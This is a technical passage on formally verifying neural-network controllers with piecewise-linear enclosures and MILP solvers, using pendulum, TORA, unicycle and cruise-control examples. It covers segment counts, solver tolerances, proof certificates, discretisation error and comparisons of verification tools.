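Three different things can make a computed set wide: the enclosure, the boxes between queries, and the true spread of the trajectories. A separate check is available for each:

- **More segments.** Double the number of segments and keep the schedule. Whatever shrinks comes from the enclosure.
- **Longer queries.** Keep the number of segments and replace short queries with a longer one. Whatever shrinks comes from wrapping, including the wider enclosures that wrapping causes.
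- **Sampled trajectories.** Simulate many starts and draw a box around the results. The true set is at least this wide, and no enclosure or schedule can make the computed set narrower.

The linear pendulum shows how the checks work together. The angle and velocity start within 0.1 of zero, and the gap in the sine is 0.05 at every step. Doubling the number of segments reduces the gap to 0.0125. The table shows the range of angles at step 25.

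| Query | Gap 0.05 | Gap 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|
| One-step queries | ±1.72 | ±1.57 |
| One 25-step query | ±0.019 | ±0.006 |
| True range | ±0.0013 | ±0.0013 |

With one-step queries, doubling the segments narrows the range by only 9%, which can make the enclosure look more accurate than it is. The long query removes nearly all of the excess width, and doubling the segments then cuts the range by more than two thirds, because most of the remaining width comes from the enclosure. The segment check is worth repeating after every change to the schedule, since a large error from one source can hide another.

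The widths from two runs can also be used to estimate the width an exact enclosure would give. If doubling the segments divides the enclosure's share of the width by four, that share in the coarser run is four thirds of the observed reduction. In the second row, the unrounded half-widths are 0.0186 and 0.0056, a reduction of 0.0130. The enclosure's share is therefore 0.0173, and subtracting it from 0.0186 leaves 0.0013, which matches the true range. The estimate is this accurate because the example is linear. With width feedback, the enclosure's share falls by more than a factor of four, and with OvertPoly's interval products it falls by only about a factor of two. Because the result is an estimate, it can't be used to prove safety.

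In the published results for the car with the 100-unit controller, the automatic schedule of *TTT* cut the ratio of computed to sampled volume from 37.7 to 3.89. The enclosure method stayed the same, so the difference comes from wrapping and its effect on the domains.

The remaining factor of 3.89 is a ratio of volumes, and the car has four state variables, so a modest excess in each width multiplies into a large factor. *TTT* also adds up the half-widths of the sets, and by this measure the computed sets are only 28% larger than the sampled ones, compared with 88% for one-step queries. A run with more segments would show how much of the 28% comes from the enclosure. Some of it may not be error, since even a million samples can miss the extreme states.

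Longer queries helped little on adaptive cruise control, so wrapping was not the main cause of the width there, and a more elaborate schedule would have been wasted effort.

A solver that stops early adds further error. Using more segments or longer queries will not remove this error and can widen the box, because both make the problem harder to solve. It is important to check that the solver finished two runs before comparing them.

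If the sampled trajectories already fill most of the computed set, the verification is about as tight as it can be. If the proof still fails, the remaining options are to change the controller, shrink the initial set or weaken the property.

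## Choosing the number of segments

More segments make an enclosure tighter but also make the solver's problem larger. The error bound for a single segment determines how many segments a given tolerance requires. The effect of the number of segments on solving time is harder to predict, and there is little published evidence about it.

### From a tolerance to a count

In the error bound M h²/8, where M is the largest curvature, the segment length h is (b − a)/n for n equal segments on a domain from a to b. Setting the bound equal to the tolerance τ and solving for n gives

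n = (b − a) √(M/(8τ)), rounded up

Ten times less error therefore takes about 3.2 times as many segments, and a domain twice as wide takes twice as many.

For the sine from 0 to π/2, M is 1. The formula gives 5.55 for a tolerance of 0.01, which rounds up to 6 segments, and 17.6 for a tolerance of 0.001, which rounds up to 18. The same formula applies to midpoint tangents, and OVERT's end conditions add about one segment per region. If the domain contains an inflection point, the formula applies to each side separately.

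Uneven spacing needs fewer segments than equal spacing. Near a point x, a segment can be as long as √(8τ/|f''(x)|), so the number needed is roughly the integral of √(|f''(x)|/(8τ)) over the domain. For the sine from 0 to π/2, this estimate is 76% of the one for equal segments. The table compares equal segments with the uneven ones that bisection finds.

| Tolerance | Equal segments | Uneven segments |
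|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 18 | 14 |

On a narrow range such as 1 to 1.2, the curvature hardly changes and uneven spacing saves nothing.

Glunt and colleagues tried 500 tolerances for the sine from 0 to 2π and found that the number of breakpoints jumps at certain critical values and is constant in between. A tolerance just above one of these values is therefore a good choice. In the table, for example, the five segments for a tolerance of 0.01 already keep the error to about 0.0074, so tightening the tolerance to that level adds no segments.

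### The 2 percent rule

In all their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the largest relative error between each function and its bounds below 2%. They did not derive the segment counts from the safety property.

If we measure the 2% error against the sine's largest value, the tolerance is 0.02, which requires four segments between 0 and π/2. One segment is enough on the pendulum's initial range of angles, because its gap is below 0.005 and 2% of the sine there is about 0.017. The 2% rule cannot apply literally at every point, since the sine is 0 at angle 0 and OVERT's printed bounds there are 0.01 away from it.

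The rule is a reasonable default, but it doesn't account for how strongly each function affects the update. In the adaptive cruise control problem, friction depends on the square of the speed. At a speed of 30, a 2% error in the square is 18, but the update multiplies the square by 0.00002, so the next acceleration changes by only 0.00036. In the pendulum, the update multiplies the sine by 0.2, so the same relative error has a far larger effect.

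### What the segments add to the solver's problem

The number of segments in a query is the number of nonlinear functions per step multiplied by the number of segments per function and the number of steps. The pendulum has one nonlinear function. The table shows how many 0/1 variables its enclosure adds to a ten-step query if every step covers the range from 0 to π/2.

| Encoding | 6 segments per bound | 18 segments per bound |
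|---|---|---|
| Hat functions | 240 | 720 |
| One variable per secant | 60 | 180 |
| Logarithmic, one code per secant | 30 | 50 |

The smaller pendulum controller has 500 ReLUs in the same query, but if few of them are undecided, the enclosure can have more variables than the controller. The pendulum example of Siefert and colleagues covers a wide range of angles and uses a controller with 20 hidden units. In that example, the plant needs 45 binary variables and the controller needs 20.

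However, these totals exaggerate the plant's share of the search. Choosing one segment rules out the others, so a chain of n segments has n cases, whereas n undecided ReLUs can have 2ⁿ. Going from 6 to 18 segments in a ten-step query multiplies the number of segment combinations by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is roughly the effect of adding 16 undecided ReLUs.

### Evidence on solving time

In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially. *TTT* estimates the complexity of branch and bound at about 2^(nm) for n steps with m decision variables each, but adds that the average case is more reasonable in practice.

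Sidrane and colleagues found that adding segments did not immediately make their problems harder to solve. Solving time was much more sensitive to the network's binary variables than to those of the dynamics. However, they give no running times for different segment counts, and they write that more binary variables generally make a problem more complex.

Two other results suggest that computation time depends on the network. Sidrane and colleagues computed reachable sets significantly faster after retraining a small TORA controller with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Akinwande and colleagues also retrained a TORA controller, which cut the time from 562 seconds to 2 with the same plant.

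But TORA is an easy test of the enclosure. Its update multiplies the sine by only 0.01, so a gap of 0.05 shifts the next velocity by 0.0005. The solver can probably prove most of the bounds there without branching on the segments.

The unicycle is a better test, since its equations multiply the speed by a sine and a cosine. Its controller had only five undecided ReLUs, yet one run still took over half an hour. Akinwande and colleagues also trained three new unicycle controllers of different sizes and ran both OvertPoly and OVERTVerify on them:

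| Hidden units | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1308 s | 9294 s |
| 500 | 1165 s | 4782 s |
| 1000 | 2952 s | 13,927 s |

The two tools encode the network in the same way, so the four- to sevenfold difference on this system must come mainly from how they handle the plant, including OvertPoly's removal of unrelated variables. But the number of 0/1 variables is a poor predictor of solving time, since the logarithmic encoding eliminated many of them and saved only 16% of the time on the unicycle.

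No published study appears to measure how the number of segments affects solving time in a closed loop with everything else fixed. *TTT* treats the tightness of the enclosure as a setting and varies the time budget instead. Siefert and colleagues vary the number of sample points for a product, but they report the size of the resulting set.

Work on other problems fills only part of this gap. *Tightening the mixed integer linear formulation for the piecewise linear approximation* (2025) states that the number of binary variables is typically proportional to the number of linear pieces, and that too many pieces can make an MILP intractable. *On Solving Chance-Constrained Models with Gaussian Mixture Distribution* (2025) tabulates solution time against the number of breakpoints, but for optimisation under uncertainty rather than for a controller and plant unrolled over time.

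The closest work deals only with networks. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) approximates networks whose smooth activation functions are learned during training. For a fixed total number of segments, it gives more segments to the units that most affect the output error. This produced consistently narrower output bounds than dividing the segments equally, in roughly the same total time.

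### Dividing the tolerance between functions

The same idea applies to a plant with several nonlinear functions. The error in the quantity that the safety property limits is again at most a weighted sum of the tolerances, Σᵢ wᵢτᵢ, where τᵢ is the tolerance for function i and wᵢ is its weight.

Glunt and colleagues describe using such a sum to find either the fewest breakpoints that keep the total error below a limit or the smallest error bound for a fixed number of breakpoints. Solving the second problem took 0.02 seconds for their example with 12 nonlinear functions. Schwartz and colleagues treat it as a knapsack problem, which means selecting the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They tabulate each unit's error for every possible number of segments, then choose one entry from each table.

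The segment-count formula gives a rule that needs no solver. Let cᵢ be (b − a)√M for function i, so that its count is proportional to cᵢ/√τᵢ. The total count for a given total error is smallest when

τᵢ is proportional to (cᵢ/wᵢ)^(2/3)

If two functions have the same domain and curvature but one has eight times the weight, it should get a quarter of the other's tolerance and twice as many segments. For these two functions, the rule saves about 13% of the segments compared with equal tolerances. The saving is larger when some functions barely affect the property, as with friction in the cruise control problem.

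The weights also depend on the time step. If the closed loop multiplies errors by 1.1 per step, an error in the first of 25 steps is almost ten times as large by the end. The first enclosure then needs about twice as many segments as the last if their domains are equally wide. In practice it may need fewer, because the early domains are often the narrowest.

### The 25-step pendulum

We can work through the whole choice of segment count by hand for the linear controller from the earlier examples, whose torque is −angle − 0.5 velocity. The pendulum starts in the original box, with angles from 1 to 1.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.2, and its angle must stay above −0.2167. The queries follow OVERT's schedule, with long queries ending at steps 10, 20 and 25.

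1. **Find the available margin.** Simulations from the corners of the initial box never go below about −0.034. With an exact sine, the lowest edge of any box in this schedule is −0.090, at step 19. This leaves a margin of 0.127 for the enclosure.
2. **Keep a reserve.** Using half the margin leaves the other half for solver tolerances and mistakes in the estimate. The allowed error is then about 0.063.
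3. **Work back to one step.** Following the errors through this schedule, with signs kept in the long queries and ignored in the one-step queries, gives an angle error of at most about 1.3 times the gap. The tolerance for the sine is therefore 0.063/1.3, or about 0.05.
4. **Divide the tolerance.** The pendulum has only one nonlinear function, so the sine gets all of it.
5. **Count the segments.** The widest domain is at step 9, where the angle ranges from −0.064 to 0.501. The formula gives 0.565 × √(1/0.4) ≈ 0.9, so one segment is enough, or one on each side of the inflection point at 0.
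6. **Solve, and refine if necessary.** If the solver reports a violation that the true equations do not reproduce, compare s with the sine of the angle at every step. Multiply each difference by its effect on the property, and add a breakpoint or tangent at the angle where the product is largest.

The user has no exact sine for the first item, but can estimate its result from two runs with different segment counts, as in the previous section.

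Here, the gap with one segment stays below 0.02 at every step, so it lowers the box at step 19 by less than 0.03. The lowest edge is then about −0.12, and the proof succeeds with 0/1 variables for the sine only where a domain contains 0.

A cruder estimate, using the single growth factor of 1.2 per step, gives an angle error of 94 times the gap. The tolerance would then be 0.0007, and the widest domain would need eight segments, although one is enough.

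### Splitting the initial set instead

Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes narrows the domains, and halving a domain reduces the gap as much as doubling the number of segments. Splitting also narrows the boxes passed between queries, and it can leave only one possible state for ReLUs that could be either active or inactive on the larger set.

The linear pendulum near upright shows when each option helps. The initial set and the gap of 0.05 are the same as in the previous section. Splitting both variables in half produces four runs. The table gives the range of angles at step 25, combined over all runs.

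| Query | No change | Twice the segments, one run | Split set, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step queries | ±1.72 | ±1.57 | ±0.81 |
| One 25-step query | ±0.019 | ±0.006 | ±0.006 |

Boxing causes most of the width in one-step queries, so only splitting helps much there. With the long query, splitting and adding segments give the same result, but adding segments takes only one run.

Where splitting works better than adding segments, a longer query may work better still. For this pendulum, proving the property with one-step queries requires splitting each variable into eight parts, which gives 64 runs. At 12.5 seconds each, the runs take 800 seconds in sequence, compared with 91 seconds for the schedule that *TTT* chose under the same timing assumptions.

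The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving the range of every variable takes 4 runs for the pendulum and 64 for the six-variable aircraft. Splitting only the variables that widen the important domains takes fewer runs.

Splitting the initial set is most useful when a tool fails on the whole set. Siefert and colleagues tested a pendulum with initial angles from 0 to 1 and initial velocities from −0.1 to 0.1. The reachable sets of three other tools grew out of control, and a fourth tool stopped after seven steps. One of the three, NNV, succeeded once the initial set was divided into 160 parts. Siefert and colleagues' method handled the whole set without splitting but took 2377 seconds, compared with 312 seconds for a smaller initial set.

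### Signs of too few or too many segments

An enclosure probably has too few segments if:

- doubling them clearly narrows the result of a long query;
- a reported violation uses values of s far from the true sine, and disappears when replayed on the true equations;
- the computed sets keep widening in long queries while the simulated trajectories draw together.

It probably has too many if:

- doubling or halving them hardly changes the sets, but changes the solving time;
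- the solver reaches its time limit and returns a looser bound than it did with a coarser enclosure;
- the gap is already smaller than the margin for rounding errors.

Adding segments does not reduce the margin for rounding errors. OVERT shifts its bounds outward by 0.01, so going from 6 to 18 equal segments between 0 and π/2 reduces the total gap only from 0.019 to 0.011, even though the secant's error falls from 0.0086 to about 0.001. Beyond 18 segments, a smaller margin would help more than extra segments, provided that it still covers the rounding errors.

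## Checking that a verdict can be trusted

Even with a margin for rounding errors, a proof can be wrong because an enclosure covers the wrong range or the solver makes a numerical mistake. An "unsafe" verdict comes with a trajectory that anyone can replay, but a "safe" verdict means only that the solver found no violation, so a reviewer has to check the steps that led to it.

### Domains that delete real trajectories

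The encoding with weights on breakpoints represents the angle as a weighted average of the breakpoints, so the angle cannot leave the enclosure's domain. Because of this hidden constraint, the program omits real trajectories that leave the domain.

Suppose a two-step program for the one-unit controller reuses the first step's domain, 1 to 1.2, for the second step. This adds the constraint angle₁ ≤ 1.2, although the real angle can reach 1.22. The constraint removes only 5% of the initial box, but that 5% includes the initial state that leads to the largest angle.

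| Domain of the second enclosure | Largest angle at step 2 |
|---|---|
| Wide enough | 1.243 |
| 1 to 1.2, reused | 1.224 |

If the property to check is that the angle never exceeds 1.23, the faulty program reports it as proved, without warning, even though it is false. If the domain contains none of the actual angles, the constraints contradict each other and the solver returns UNSAT for every property.

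Hat functions do not restrict the angle to the domain, and their values are wrong outside it. For example, OVERT's printed bounds are for angles from −π/2 to π/2. At an angle of −2, they force s to lie between −1.77 and −1.62, but the true sine is −0.91.

Three tests catch such faults:

- Compare the box from each one-step query with the domain of the next enclosure. The query must not already contain that enclosure, or the hidden constraint will shrink the box.
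- Solve the program without the negated property. The answer has to be SAT.
- Simulate some trajectories and insert their values into the program, with s = sin(angle). If a constraint fails by more than rounding error, the program excludes real behaviour.

Comparing computed sets with simulations can also expose numerical errors. Sidrane and colleagues ran another tool, NNV, on the small pendulum controller. Its sets grew to about 10⁶ wide, and from step 21 they no longer contained the true reachable set. At steps 24 and 25 they had collapsed to lines, probably because of numerical errors. NNV did not prove the property here, but a collapsed set could easily miss an unsafe region.

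### Errors in the bounds

If a program misses an inflection point, it can place a secant on the wrong side of the curve. Testing the sign of the second derivative only at sample points can miss inflection points. For example, a second derivative equal to (x − 0.55)² − 0.0001 is positive at every multiple of 0.1 but negative between 0.54 and 0.56.

Certified root finding uses interval arithmetic to bound the second derivative over an interval. If the bounds exclude zero, the interval contains no inflection point. Otherwise, the method splits the interval and repeats. On tiny intervals where the bounds still include zero, the program can use constant bounds.

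A reviewer can also check the finished bounds without knowing how the program built them. For example, the first lower bound on the sine is the secant 0.876x from 0 to 0.881, lowered by 0.01. The distance between the sine and this line changes at a rate of at most 0.24, so if it is at least 0.01 at points spaced 0.02 apart, it cannot fall below 0.007 between them. About 45 evaluations are therefore enough to prove this segment valid.

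Rounding errors in double-precision arithmetic are around 10⁻¹⁶ for numbers of this size, so OVERT's margin of 0.01 is more than enough and also covers coefficients rounded to three decimals. But the margin has to be present at every breakpoint. OVERT's printed upper bound for the sine is −1.00 at the left end, where the shift should give −0.99. The bound is still valid there, but its margin is only about 0.0005.

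### The solver's proven bound

OVERT builds its boxes from the solver's proven bounds rather than the best solutions found. Suppose a solver minimising the next velocity stops with a best solution of 0.172 and a proven lower bound of 0.167, and the true minimum is 0.168. Starting the box at 0.172 would leave out reachable states, so OVERT starts it at 0.167, which includes them all. Sidrane and colleagues report that using the proven bound adds little looseness in practice.

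Similarly, if the solver reaches its time limit on a feasibility query without finding a violation, the result is "unknown", not "safe".

Even the proven bound comes from floating-point arithmetic. In an older manual page, *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning*, Gurobi says it cannot mathematically prove that a returned MILP solution is truly optimal.

### Tolerances and large constants

By default, Gurobi allows a solution to violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶ and a 0/1 variable to differ from 0 or 1 by up to 10⁻⁵. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* shows how this affects big-M constraints. With x ≤ 10⁶y, y = 0.0000099999 counts as 0 but allows x to reach 9.999. Reducing the coefficient to 10³ limits x to 0.01.

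The ReLU constraint r ≤ bd has the same form. With b = 0.2, an inactive unit can output at most 0.000002, but with b = 10⁶ it can output as much as 10. This effect only adds trajectories, so it causes spurious violations rather than false proofs.

Very large or very small coefficients can also make the solver miss solutions. Gurobi demonstrates this with a linear program that has a known optimum. Rescaling its variables by random factors of up to 10⁸ should not change the optimal value, but after the rescaling, the solver reported "Infeasible or unbounded model". Software that treats this message as UNSAT would declare an unsafe system safe.

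Tight bounds on the ReLU inputs reduce numerical error. Gurobi also recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other. If a verdict changes when the feasibility tolerance is lowered to 10⁻⁹, the MILP is on the border between feasible and infeasible, and neither verdict is reliable.

### Published failures

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the verifier whose ReLU encoding OVERT adopted. MIPVerify used Gurobi to prove that small changes to an image could not change a network's classification. Jia and Rinard dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, then searched near the decision boundary with random changes of about 10⁻⁷. They tested 64 images on five implementations of the network arithmetic, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that the network misclassified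 despite the proof.

These failures occurred close to the boundary, so proving a slightly stronger property is a sensible precaution. For the pendulum, this could mean proving that the angle stays above −0.21 instead of −0.2167. But Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because a network can amplify rounding errors by any factor.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents networks whose violations a verifier can miss because of rounding error. One unit adds a huge number, adds 1 and then subtracts the huge number. The correct result is 1, but in double precision it can be 0, depending on the order of the operations. MIPVerify missed the resulting violation in every test of the basic network, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK, which is the default solver in OVERT's code.

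Checking for huge weights is not enough to rule out this attack. Zombori and colleagues spread the large number over 20 or 50 layers, and the attack still nearly always worked. For the smallest number they tried, this reduced the average weight to about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. A team that trained its own controller has little reason to expect such a construction, but a reviewer who receives a controller from someone else should consider the possibility.

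Verifying the controller's floating-point code directly is not yet a reliable alternative. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), seven software verifiers each ran on 912 problems. They returned only 970 definite verdicts in total, and 213 of these were wrong.

### Proof certificates

A solver can also export a proof that a separate program checks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that this approach is used because a small proof checker is feasible to verify, while a complex solver usually is not.

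For example, the claim from the SMT section that the one-unit controller keeps the next velocity above 0.15 has a very short proof. If the ReLU is inactive, the next velocity is velocity + 0.2s. The proof multiplies three known inequalities by non-negative numbers:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| velocity ≥ 0 | 1 |
| s − 0.4528 angle ≥ 0.3886 | 0.2 |
| angle ≥ 1 | 0.09056 |

Adding the results gives velocity + 0.2s ≥ 0.16828. If the ReLU is active, a similar sum gives a next velocity of at least 0.18639. The checker only has to do this arithmetic in exact fractions and confirm that the two cases cover every possibility. The solver may use floating point to find the multipliers, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) points out.

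MILP solvers can now produce proofs of their results. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a mode that solves MILPs exactly, without tolerances, and can write a certificate. One of the available certificate checkers is formally verified. The certificate does not cover presolving, the simplification of the problem before the search starts. The exact mode is about ten times slower than the default mode and solved 161 benchmark runs within two hours, compared with 342 for the default.

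Certificates can be very large. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports 14 GB of certificates for a problem divided into parts, while an earlier estimate for a single sequential run exceeded 1 TB. Splitting the pendulum's initial set could also make its certificates smaller, but someone would then have to check that the parts cover the whole set.

The SMT solver Marabou can record the multipliers behind each bound it derives, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes. Here too, the proof leaves out preprocessing. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds a proof checker with a formally verified core. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary proof steps, which reduced average proof size by 37% to 82%.

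A certificate shows only that the solver's version of the problem has no solution. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a solver that silently ignored some commands in its input and then produced a valid proof for the wrong problem. The paper also reports proof checkers that accepted false proofs.

An enclosure needs its own proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines a proof that a simplified network over-approximates the original with a proof about the simplified network. For the pendulum, the same approach combines a proof that the bounds enclose the sine with a certificate for the program that uses those bounds.

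### Replaying a violation

An "unsafe" verdict is much easier to check:

1. Take the initial state from the solver's trajectory and discard the other values. If the state lies slightly outside the initial set because of a tolerance, move it to the nearest point inside.
2. Simulate the true transition function with the real controller.
3. Check the property at every step.

The following examples use the one-unit controller and OVERT's two-segment bounds for the sine from 0 to π/2. The property is an upper limit on the velocity after one step.

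| Limit | Solver's start (angle, velocity) | Solver's next velocity | Replayed velocity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1, 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.368 | Real violation |
| 0.38 | 1, 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.368 | Spurious |
| 0.29 | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.278 | Spurious |

With a limit of 0.36, the replay confirms the violation even though the solver's velocity is wrong. With a limit of 0.29, the solver's trajectory is spurious, but the property is still false because the start at angle 1 and velocity 0.2 violates it. A failed replay therefore does not show that the system is safe, so it is worth simulating other starts before refining the enclosure and solving again.

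If the replayed value is very close to the limit, rounding errors in the simulation could change the outcome, so the replay needs higher precision or interval arithmetic.

### The error of the Euler step

No check so far compares the discrete rule with the continuous pendulum. Suppose the pendulum starts at angle 1 and velocity 0.2, where the one-unit controller applies no torque, and the torque stays at zero throughout the step.

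| | Angle | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Euler's rule | 1.0200 | 0.3683 |
| Continuous pendulum | 1.0285 | 0.3697 |
| Euler error | 0.0085 | 0.0014 |
| Largest error from the one-segment enclosure | 0 | 0.0009 |

The Euler error is larger than the enclosure error in both variables, and adding segments does not reduce it. A proof about the continuous pendulum needs an error term in each update:

next angle = angle + 0.1 velocity + e₁

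next velocity = velocity + 0.2s + 0.8u + e₂

By Taylor's theorem, e₁ is 0.005 × acceleration at some moment during the step, and e₂ is 0.01 × velocity × cos(angle) at some moment during the step. The ranges for these terms must therefore cover the whole step, not just its start.

For the initial box, the sine is at most 1 and the torque is never positive, so the acceleration is at most 2. The velocity then stays below 0.4 and the angle below 1.24. Even the strongest torque, −0.2, leaves the acceleration positive at these angles, so the velocity stays at or above 0 and the angle at or above 1. This gives

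0 ≤ e₁ ≤ 0.0095 and 0 ≤ e₂ ≤ 0.0022

These are linear constraints and need no 0/1 variables. Later steps need their own ranges, computed from their own boxes.

A better angle update makes e₁ much smaller. Adding half the acceleration times the squared time step gives

next angle = angle + 0.1 velocity + 0.01s + 0.04u + e₁

This update uses only variables already in the program, and e₁ is now below 0.0001. Correcting the velocity update in a similar way would require the product of velocity and cosine.

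The disturbance set in the model of Akinwande and colleagues can hold such terms. In their car example, it allows an error of ±0.0001 in the speed equation. Their formula multiplies the error by the time step, so a user has to divide e₁ and e₂ by 0.1 before entering them. (The printed formula also multiplies the current state by the time step, which must be a misplaced bracket.)

The error terms can also cover rounding in the deployed controller. If its torque differs from the exact network's by up to 10⁻⁶, widening the range of e₂ by 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ on each side accounts for the difference.

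The angle could still cross the limit between two steps. Between them, it differs from the straight line joining its values at the two steps by at most M h²/8, which is 0.00125 M, where M is the largest acceleration. If the acceleration is at most 1.9, the difference is at most 0.0024, so an angle above −0.2143 at both steps stays above −0.2167 between them.

### A reviewer's checklist

For a "safe" verdict:

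- Every domain contains the box from the preceding one-step query.
- Simulated trajectories satisfy all the constraints, and the program is feasible without the negated property.
- A certified method found the inflection points, or a separate check confirmed the finished bounds.
- The outward margin is present at every breakpoint.
- Boxes use the solver's proven bounds, and only a definite "infeasible" counts as UNSAT.
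- The big-M constants are tight, and the verdict survives a stricter tolerance and a slightly stronger property.
- If there is a certificate, an independent checker accepted it for the intended problem, and the report states whether it covers presolving.

For an "unsafe" verdict:

- The start lies in the initial set.
- The violation occurs when the real controller and the true transition function run from that start.

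For claims about the physical system:

- The transition function includes a bound on the discretisation error at every step.
- The property has enough margin to cover the motion between steps.
- The error terms cover the arithmetic of the deployed controller.

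## Deciding when to use this method and when another

Piecewise-linear enclosures and a MILP solver work best for a limited number of discrete steps and a ReLU controller with few units that could be either active or inactive. Other tools represent the reachable set in a form that takes less computation to propagate through the closed loop. A user can also work backwards from the unsafe region, or prove a property of a single step that implies safety for any number of steps.

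### Other ways to store a reachable set

NNV, a MATLAB toolbox for neural network verification, uses star sets. A star has a centre c, direction vectors v₁ to vₖ, and linear inequalities on weights α₁ to αₖ. It contains every point c + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ whose weights satisfy the inequalities. A linear update changes only the centre and the directions, so it adds no error. A ReLU whose input can have either sign splits the star in two. NNV's exact method keeps both parts, so the number of stars can double with every such ReLU. Its approximate method keeps one star and adds a weight for the ReLU's output, constrained by the same triangle relaxation that a MILP solver starts from before it branches.

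CORA, another MATLAB toolbox, uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope contains the points c + p₁g₁ + … + pₖgₖ, where each factor pᵢ ranges from −1 to 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors. For example, the points (p, p²) form an arc of a parabola, which no star can represent exactly because stars are convex. Akinwande and colleagues describe CORA as combining linear or polynomial approximations of the plant with a non-convex set around the network's outputs.

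A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that covers the error. The polynomial represents how the current state depends on the initial state, which limits the wrapping effect. The tool POLAR uses Taylor models for the whole loop, while JuliaReach uses them for the plant and zonotopes for the network.

The sine shows where polynomials do better than line segments. On the pendulum's initial range, write the angle as 1.1 + 0.1p, with p between −1 and 1. Then

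sin(angle) = 0.89121 + 0.04536p − 0.00446p² + e

and the error e stays below 0.0001 in size. The one-segment enclosure on the same range has a gap of almost 0.005. From −π/2 to π/2 the order reverses. A second-order expansion around 0 is just the line s = angle, which is off by 0.57 at the ends, while OVERT's four-segment bounds have a largest gap of 0.159. Fitting the quadratic to the whole interval, as Chebyshev polynomials nearly do, reduces the error to about 0.14, and a Taylor polynomial of degree five reduces it to 0.005. But high degrees become expensive when the loop applies the formula again and again.

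Polynomials approximate the corner of a ReLU poorly. If the input lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the best quadratic is off by up to 0.0125, and halving the range only halves the error. A MILP represents the ReLU exactly with one 0/1 variable. Polynomial methods therefore suit smooth plants, narrow sets and smooth activation functions such as tanh, while MILP methods suit wide sets and ReLUs whose inputs can be positive or negative.

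Hybrid zonotopes can represent piecewise-linear enclosures directly. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope whose factors are linked by linear equations, with some factors restricted to −1 or 1. Each combination of values for these binary factors gives a convex piece, so n binary factors can describe up to 2ⁿ pieces. Siefert and colleagues build one set that contains every combination of state, input and next state that the enclosure allows, and a second set for the controller. Intersecting the two gives the closed-loop set. To advance one step, they intersect this set with the current reachable set and keep only the next state. This takes no optimisation, and a step took about 5 milliseconds in their first pendulum example.

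Finding where the resulting set lies is slow, because the representation describes it only implicitly and the method postpones the combinatorial work until this step. In the same example, bounding the sets along the axes took 34 seconds for all 15 steps, and plotting them took about two hours. Siefert and colleagues also replaced the set with a simpler one every third step to stop its representation from growing, which took 49 seconds each time.

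Hybrid zonotopes have a clear advantage on systems with logic. Siefert and colleagues tested a system with 60 Boolean state variables over 30 steps. With hybrid zonotopes, computation time grew polynomially with the number of steps, while polynomial logical zonotopes took hours for horizons longer than five steps.

### Comparisons between tools

The OVERT paper's comparison with NNV is now mainly of historical interest. Sidrane and colleagues ran both tools on two small controllers, with a 12-hour limit and without splitting the initial set. On the pendulum, OVERT proved the property in 99 seconds, while NNV took 483 seconds and produced sets too loose for a proof. On TORA, OVERT took 232 seconds and NNV did not finish.

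At the time, NNV supported only continuous-time plants, so Sidrane and colleagues added discrete-time support. They used NNV's approximate star method, which is meant to avoid splitting sets, but by step 8 on TORA it was tracking nearly two million polytopes. This may be due more to their setup than to star sets in general.

Akinwande and colleagues more recently compared OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and a discrete-time version of CORA on the same desktop processor. The table gives each tool's running time and the volume of its final reachable set.

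| Benchmark | Steps | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 1.12 s, 0.0527 | 0.73 s, 0.0524 | 0.71 s, 1.84 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 12.3 s, 0.0134 | 110.9 s, 0.0132 | 4.8 s, 684,160 |
| TORA | 20 | 562 s, 0.666 | 984 s, 0.643 | Not proved, 603 |
| Unicycle | 50 | 3941 s, 0.0000156 | 16,348 s, 0.0000098 | Crashed |

(The paper's text describes OvertPoly as about 1.8 times as fast as CORA on TORA. The figures give that ratio for OVERTVerify, and CORA did not prove the property.)

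CORA was the fastest tool on both benchmarks that it proved. The sides of its cruise control set were on average about 19 times as long as OVERTVerify's, but it could still prove the property, which involves only some of the six state variables. On TORA, the property limits all four variables, and CORA's set was too large to prove it.

The volumes understate how precise CORA can be, because Akinwande and colleagues ran it at the lowest-precision settings that still proved each property. These settings also make its times look better. They had to estimate CORA's volumes by sampling on a grid, because it cannot compute the volume of a polynomial zonotope. Their team includes an author of OVERTVerify but no CORA developer, so they knew the other two tools as developers.

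Running every tool in discrete time means they all solve the same problem, but CORA's users usually have continuous-time problems. A continuous-time analysis also covers the motion between steps, which OvertPoly and OVERTVerify could cover only by adding the error terms from the previous section.

The unicycle crash was probably also due to this particular setup, since CORA completed that benchmark in the later comparison with CLIPPER. Both tools took less than a minute and a half there, so 3941 seconds is no longer a typical time for an enclosure-based proof.

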